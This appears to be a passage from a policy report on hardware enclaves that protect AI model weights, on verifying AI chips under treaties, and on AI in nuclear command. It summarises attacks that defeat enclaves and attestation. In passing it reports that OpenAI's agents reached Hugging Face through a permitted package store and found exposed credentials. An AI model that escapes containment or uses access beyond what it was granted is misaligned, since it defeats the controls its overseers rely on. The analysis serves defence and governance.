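An enclave resembles an exclusion region because both protect what is inside from what is outside. The key service works somewhat like a stronglink, since it withholds the key to the weights until it receives the right pattern, in this case a software fingerprint. Anyone who learns a stronglink's pattern could enter it, but the fingerprint can be public because the key service also requires a signature that only a certified chip should be able to produce.

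Keeping energy out of an exclusion region protects the world because the parts inside do nothing without it. A dangerous AI model is different, because the harm comes from what it sends out. The enclave lets the model receive questions and then encrypts and delivers its answers, whatever they contain. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves decisions about where outputs may go to the customer, and limits the guarantee as follows:

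| Threat | Covered by the enclave's guarantee? |
|---|---|
| An administrator of the host reads the program's memory | Yes |
| A thief copies unencrypted weights from a disk | Yes |
| The model's provider supplies malicious software | No |
| The code inside the enclave has a flaw | No |
| The application records customers' data | No |
| Information leaks through side channels, such as timing | No |
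| Somebody attacks the hardware physically | No |
| The operator cuts the power or the network | No |

Gloria Z gives the example of a person who runs a software agent in an enclave at Amazon. The agent uses Anthropic's Claude, so it sends its prompts to Anthropic. Amazon can't read the prompts in the enclave, but Anthropic still receives them. Similarly, enclaves would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face through the package store, because the connection to the store was permitted.

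An enclave can make containment harder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the hardware disables debugging tools inside an enclave so that nobody outside can monitor or alter the program. This also prevents a safety team from monitoring the program from the host, so the developer would have to put the monitor inside the enclave or at its exit.

The operator can still switch the machine off. A customer who needs a reliable service may see that as a weakness, but it is useful to someone who has to stop a dangerous model.

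### Physical access to the memory

In 2025 several research groups showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat current enclaves cheaply. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers using a module that cost less than 50 euros. The attack required only limited access to the server's motherboard, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that software updates could not fix the problem.

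That work and a similar finding from Georgia Tech and Purdue University concerned DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025, the American group extended its result to the newer DDR5 in *TEE.fail*. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers could also defeat attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

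The processor makers answered that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers these attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. After the KU Leuven finding, Intel had urged customers to protect their machines physically and said that a feature of some of its processors could add protection.

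NVIDIA's position is less consistent. In their August 2025 paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including devices that spy on the connection to memory, and exclude only "sophisticated" attacks. But the main processor's memory depends on Intel's or AMD's encryption, and neither company guarantees that its encryption will withstand such devices, so a customer who combines NVIDIA's hardware with either company's processor gets the weaker guarantee.

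Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is reasonable for a bank that rents a server in a guarded building and mainly worries about hackers. It is much less reasonable when the adversary owns the building or has bribed a technician.

Some recent attacks do not need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that let a malicious cloud host, the kind of attacker enclaves are meant to stop, read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge attestation reports.

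Attestation can correctly identify a server's software without establishing which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that a customer's software could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

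### Protecting a model's weights

For models that would be dangerous if stolen, RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends enclaves, when available, at the top two of its five security levels. The best argument for enclaves is that they let fewer people and programs read the weights. Anyone who takes over an ordinary server can copy the weights from its memory, but an enclave keeps them encrypted everywhere outside itself, so a thief also needs the key. If the developer trained the model in an enclave too, even its own staff might never have access to the unencrypted weights.

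How much an enclave protects a model depends heavily on who controls the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a developer that stores its encrypted weights and their key with the same cloud company. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could change the rules for releasing the key and then decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. RAND's top two security levels therefore require the enclave to generate and hold the key. If the key service is separate, a developer can keep it offline except when a machine needs to load the model.

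The software inside must not leak the weights either, so its owner has to examine both the source code and the process that turns it into a working program. Old versions with known flaws are another risk, because if the key service still accepts the fingerprint of one, an attacker can run that version and use it to obtain the key.

The main objection is that the same RAND levels also require protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. Current enclaves can't meet that requirement without guards, locks and reliable staff. Enclaves are still worth using because they can stop an attacker who has taken over the host remotely, and because a limit on outgoing data does not depend on them.

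Developers are also trying to standardise the rules for releasing keys. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal by the company OPAQUE to tie a model's weights to approved chips. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it does not show that the hardware can enforce the rules.

### Verifying how others use AI chips

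Governments that agreed to restrict AI would need a way to check one another's data centres. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), lists computing power among the most promising things to verify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that report their location or need a licence to operate. With enclaves, each machine could attest that it runs only approved software. That software might filter dangerous requests and keep a log for inspectors.

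Gloria Z makes a strong case for hardware enclaves. Inspectors could check the rules that the software applies without reading anyone's conversations, so a government would not need mass surveillance to enforce safety rules. Companies also have a commercial reason to build much of the technology, because customers already pay for private AI services that rely on it.

But an enclave normally protects a customer from a dishonest operator, while under a treaty the operator may be a government that wants to cheat. That government has physical access to the chips and may have influence over their manufacturer. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could produce false attestations without having a chip. Gloria Z considers these keys perhaps the hardest problem, and expects designs that outsiders can inspect to help with other problems.

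Attestation also covers one virtual machine, not everything in the building. An operator could show inspectors an approved machine and run an unapproved one beside it. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ hidden operations per second

At that rate, the hidden work would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence, such as records of electricity use and surprise checks, to account for nearly all the computing power.

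*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. On-chip metering might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. One proposed design places a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Unlike an ordinary enclave, this barrier would control traffic in both directions. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

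*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) instead proposes purpose-built verification hardware, along with a data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse private information without revealing it.

Ansari argues that treaty hardware only has to be tamper-evident, meaning inspectors can tell if someone has interfered with it, and compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of how countries use nuclear material. This standard is sensible for a treaty, because other governments can respond once they discover a violation. It is much less useful for protecting model weights, because discovering a theft does not recover the stolen copy.

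### Keys, mathematics and the five conditions

For an exclusion region, harm requires energy above a known threshold. The comparable quantity for encryption is the number of guesses needed to find the key. The links to NVIDIA's GPUs use 256-bit keys, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible keys. Trying half of them at a billion billion guesses per second would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ years, a far larger margin than any metal barrier has.

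However, a thief who obtains the key doesn't need to guess it. With encryption, a 32-byte key has to be kept secret instead of a terabyte of weights. The key's small size makes it easier to lock inside a chip, but also easier to leak, even over a link too slow to carry the weights. The thief would still need the encrypted weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker can get those.

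An enclave's protection depends only partly on material properties. The chip has to hold the keys physically, but the rest of the protection relies on the assumption that nobody knows a much faster way to find them than guessing. Long experience supports that assumption for the best ciphers, though nobody has proved it. A mathematical discovery could weaken every enclave that uses the same cipher at once, whereas it couldn't change how well aluminium conducts electricity. The physical attacks of 2025 show another limit, because they did not require trying every possible 256-bit key.

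An enclave has fewer intended openings than a typical sandbox. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, its software communicates with the outside only through one defined channel to the host. But there are also links to the GPU and between GPUs, and activity can leak information indirectly, which is why NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode. Fabricked showed that the hardware could also contain an opening its designers missed.

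Enclaves exist because of attackers, who do search for such openings. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims only to ensure that an attack is not "economically or logically viable". Whether it is viable depends on what the enclave holds. An attacker might not spend $1,000 on equipment to steal one person's medical record, but that is a trivial expense for the weights of a leading AI model.

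Finally, the GPU destroys its temporary keys when it resets, which makes any data still encrypted with them unreadable. This is a little like a weaklink, which fails in a fire before the barrier does, but somebody may be able to read an enclave's memory without causing a reset.

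## AI inside nuclear command and the barrier around the warhead

Armed forces could use AI to detect attacks, plan strikes or carry messages, all of which happen far from the warhead. The barrier around each warhead would still keep out energy from fires, crashes and lightning, and open for a valid order. An AI system could therefore help cause a nuclear detonation by giving a leader a false reason to order an attack, without defeating any part of the warhead.

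### From a false warning to open stronglinks

In November 1979, a training tape in an operational computer of the American nuclear command system caused a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have reported the tape's data as a real attack. A realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack, so spotting the mistake requires checking something other than the sensor data.

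*Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) describes a hypothetical system in which such a mistake could spread. One set of AI models searches sensor data for signs of conflict, and another searches intelligence, media reports and other text for anything unusual. Their combined threat analysis goes to the leader and to a third set of models, which suggests military responses. An error in the analysis would reach the leader twice, first as a warning and then as the basis for the suggested response.

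Suppose a country with such a system repeats the 1979 mistake. The table traces the false warning through a simplified, hypothetical chain of command to the warhead.

| Stage | Condition for the next stage | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The signals look like an attack | They do, because training data imitates one |
| AI assessment | The combined data fits an attack | It does |
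| Leader's decision | The leader believes the attack is real and orders a strike | The leader trusts the assessment |
| Chain of command | The order comes from someone with authority | It does |
| Intent stronglink | The correct pattern arrives | It does, because the crew is following a genuine order |
| Flight stronglink | The weapon goes through its intended flight | It does |

The leader is the last person in the table who has to judge whether the attack is real. After that, people and equipment check only whether the order is genuine and the weapon is on its intended flight, and both stronglinks open as designed if those checks pass.

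A third stronglink or thicker metal would not stop a mistaken order, because no stray energy is involved. The Walske limits don't cover this case either, since they apply only before the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. A warhead that could reject a mistaken order would need its own information about the world. It might also reject a correct order, which would break the "always" half of the always/never rule.

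The barrier would still protect against some AI failures. If faulty AI software caused launch equipment to send stray current or random commands to a warhead, those signals would be very unlikely to match the patterns that open the stronglinks. But an AI agent that had obtained the intent pattern could send it correctly. Agents can find and use exposed credentials, as OpenAI's did, so no AI system should have access to the pattern.

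### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Missile warning systems use rule-based programs to identify a launch and work out the missile's path, and people then check the result. A newer system, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks.

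In intelligence work, image recognition can look for mobile missile launchers and submarines, and language software can search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. Predictive software can use data on troop movements and supply lines to estimate how likely threats are. Expert systems, which apply stored rules and specialist knowledge, can direct information to commanders and help them decide faster. Other programs predict when equipment will fail, so crews can replace parts in time. Lin adds planning strikes before a conflict, such as finding the best flight path for a cruise missile.

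Most of these uses, apart from maintenance and planning, affect what leaders believe about an enemy, and none requires a connection to a weapon.

It is unclear how far these uses have gone. The primer does not always separate existing uses from possible ones, and Lin says the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan seems to mean newer machine-learning systems, while Mishra and Reiner also count older rule-based programs as AI.

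American plans have changed, however. Mishra and Reiner note that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Faster analysis is useful if it gives people more time to question the result, but harmful if commanders instead expect a faster decision.

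### The 2024 statement and American rules

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding, and it covers only the decision itself, so a leader who ordered a strike because of a false warning from an AI system would still be acting consistently with it.

The American government has made a broader commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments. But Lin points out that such commitments don't define the human's role. For example, they don't specify whether a person must assess the warning data or may simply pass on a computer's assessment.

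In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress set out a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (quoted in Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). Because it says "should", the policy is weaker than a ban. The safeguards it lists include checks that an order is authentic and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section.

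In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year with a stricter rule, which would prohibit AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. It would also elaborate on an existing Pentagon requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which has lacked a clear definition. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets.

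The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, does address nuclear targeting. It lists AI used to select nuclear targets, or to carry out a launch or detonation, among "high-consequence" applications. Before the military could deploy such an application, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and had fallback procedures and adequate logs.

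The Senate committee's draft made slow progress. On 23 July, senators withdrew a motion to take up the bill (BillTrack50, 2026). The House had passed its own version by mid-October, but in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) could still compare it only with the Senate committee's draft. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits.

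Even the committee's ban would permit the hypothetical chain in the table, because a person makes the decision to launch.

### Which uses to allow

Lin prefers to judge each use separately and considers it less risky if:

- mistakes have minor consequences;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- people can check the output against clear facts;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
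- an independent safeguard can limit the worst effects of a failure.

Predictive maintenance meets most of these criteria. If the software fails, crews can go back to replacing parts on a fixed schedule. Attack warning does much worse, because a mistake could start a nuclear war and leaders may have only minutes to review the output. Lin suggests that a use makes more sense the more criteria it meets. This is a reasonable guide for most uses, but the possibility of catastrophe should count for more than, say, the existence of a similar commercial product.

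The time available for review also depends on the weapons. A country may plan to launch missiles from fixed silos as soon as it detects an attack, before incoming warheads can destroy them. Lin observes that a country without these missiles would have less reason to hurry, but takes no position on whether to remove them. Removing them would reduce the danger from any false warning, whether or not AI produced it.

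Shanahan is more concerned about AI that nobody regards as part of nuclear command. The U.S. Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, and many more ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence systems can feed into them. A language model might summarise reports for a conventional operation, and an error in the summary might later influence a nuclear plan. The planners might not know that AI had been involved.

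Such errors can build on one another as they pass between systems, and people under stress tend to trust a computer's conclusion too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Shanahan therefore wants people to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. In this view, automated launch authority is relatively easy to prohibit because its risks are well understood, but AI's indirect influence is harder to find.

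Leveson, the MIT engineer who praised the warhead's three safety principles, would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. The 2019 essay recommends replacing software with simple hardware where possible, air-gapping critical systems and using only the most rigorous development methods. AI fails this standard because engineers cannot show that it is trustworthy enough.

The essay's point about accidents in which no part fails applies here too. A person or computer controlling a system acts on a model of what is happening, and a wrong model can lead to an unsafe command. Leveson illustrates this with a fictional missile-defence system based on an analysis of a real one. Crews sometimes connect its launch station to simulated interceptors for tests. If they switch to live interceptors, the control computer could send a test command to a live weapon in the short time before it registers the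 change. As with the training tape in 1979, test data and real operations would mix without any equipment failing.

AI has improved greatly since 2019, but better average performance does not fully address Leveson's concern, because people may be more likely to trust a wrong output from a system that is nearly always right. Excluding AI also has a drawback, since AI might help people resolve conflicting warnings or notice a false one. The case for exclusion is therefore most convincing for systems whose output could prompt a launch within minutes, and much less convincing for those used in maintenance.

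### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises of human control are not enough and that governments should agree to keep the probability of accidental launch below a set limit, such as 1 in 10 million per year. Each country could choose its own mixture of people, AI and older technology, as long as the whole system stayed below the limit.

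The idea comes from nuclear power regulation. American regulators once prescribed safety features without explicitly considering how likely each kind of accident was. In 1986 they set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

Unlike the Walske limits, this ceiling would cover launches that leaders order because of false information. Saltini and Pan describe how analysts could estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that follows an initial fault through each safeguard. In their example, an AI system generates false threat data. Backup systems might correct the error, or people might check the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, the false data becomes the basis for a recommendation to strike.

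Suppose, with invented numbers, that this fault happens once a year. The backup systems miss it 1 time in 100, officers then miss it 1 time in 100, and the leader then orders a strike 1 time in 100. The yearly probability of a mistaken launch is about:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

That is already ten times the proposed ceiling. Now suppose that the officers look at the AI system's combined picture instead of the original data, so they miss half of the errors that get past the backups:

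0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 in 20,000

The risk is now 500 times the ceiling, although the number of safeguards has not changed. The officers have become much less useful because they depend on the system they are supposed to check.

No test could confirm that a country meets the ceiling. Under the formula used earlier for stronglinks, a country would need about 6.9 million years without an accidental launch to establish with 50% confidence that its yearly risk is below 1 in 10 million. Eighty years without one would establish, with the same confidence, only that the yearly risk is below about 1 in 115. It is also impossible to measure a leader's response to a false alarm the way Sandia's engineers measured melting points. Leveson makes the related objection that such probabilities assume random failures, whereas software and people don't fail at random.

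Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organisational behaviour poorly, and that governments may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence. They still consider the effort worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Event trees can help a government compare two designs, as the fiftyfold difference in the example shows. But an official number can reassure people without good reason, as the U.S. Army's estimate for its Safeguard missiles could have done in 1972.

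### No automated path to launch

An isolation rule would set a design requirement instead of a probability. It might forbid any automated path from an AI output to a launch function. Launch functions would include creating, authenticating and sending a launch order, releasing the codes that permit it, and commanding a weapon to arm or fire. AI could inform a person, but that person would have to enter any order on equipment with no connection to the AI system.

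Under such a rule, a warning system could show its assessment on a screen if the computer behind the screen had no link to the equipment that sends orders. Maintenance software needs to receive readings from missiles but not send anything back, so a one-way link would suit it. AI would not be allowed to check whether a launch order was authentic if its answer went straight to the launch equipment.

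Planning is a harder case because a flight path calculated by AI must eventually reach the missile, where it helps determine what the missile hits. If the rule ignored target data, an AI error could send a correctly authorised weapon to the wrong place. Planners would need separate software, without AI, to check the route and target before anyone loaded them. Carrying the file across on a drive would not solve the problem, because Stuxnet crossed an air gap that way.

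Inspectors would also have to look for indirect paths. An AI system might write to a database that an ordinary planning program reads, and that program might send files to a launch computer. OpenAI's agents also reached the internet indirectly, through the package store.

The rule would therefore require a complete list of the links into the launch equipment. Such a list is much easier to compile for equipment with a few simple connections, which is another reason to follow Leveson's advice on hardware.

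### Influence through people

The main objection is that an AI system can influence a launch function through people. Lin imagines an automated system that processes all the sensor data and gives the national leader a confident recommendation. This would satisfy the isolation rule and technically keep a human in the loop, but the leader would have no other information on which to base a decision. If the leader accepts every recommendation, the arrangement is little safer than connecting the system directly to the launch function.

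The isolation rule would leave the risk in the event tree at 1 in 20,000, because every failure in that example already passes through the officers and the leader. Assaad and Williams add that this kind of influence is hard to trace. Even after a crisis, investigators might not be able to tell how much a threat analysis had changed somebody's mind.

Technicians can at least check that an AI system has no connection to launch equipment. They can trace every cable to the equipment, look for radios and confirm that no data from the system arrives. They don't need to understand the AI model or predict what it might do. If they are right that there is no connection, no software error can start a launch without a person, and an AI agent looking for a route to the equipment won't find one. They would have to repeat the inspection after every change, as the missing clamp at Pantex showed.

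This reply works better within a country than between rivals. Lin doubts that governments could verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs. Inspectors could avoid that problem by looking for a connection instead, but foreign inspectors would need access to some of the most secret equipment a country has, so a government is more likely to use the rule to check its own forces.

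The human route needs other protection. With the disclosure Shanahan recommends, leaders would know which parts of an assessment came from AI. Officers also need at least one source of warning that does not pass through the AI system, and enough time to consult it. For example, if a training file entered the AI system's data, a radar crew looking at its own screen would still see no missiles.
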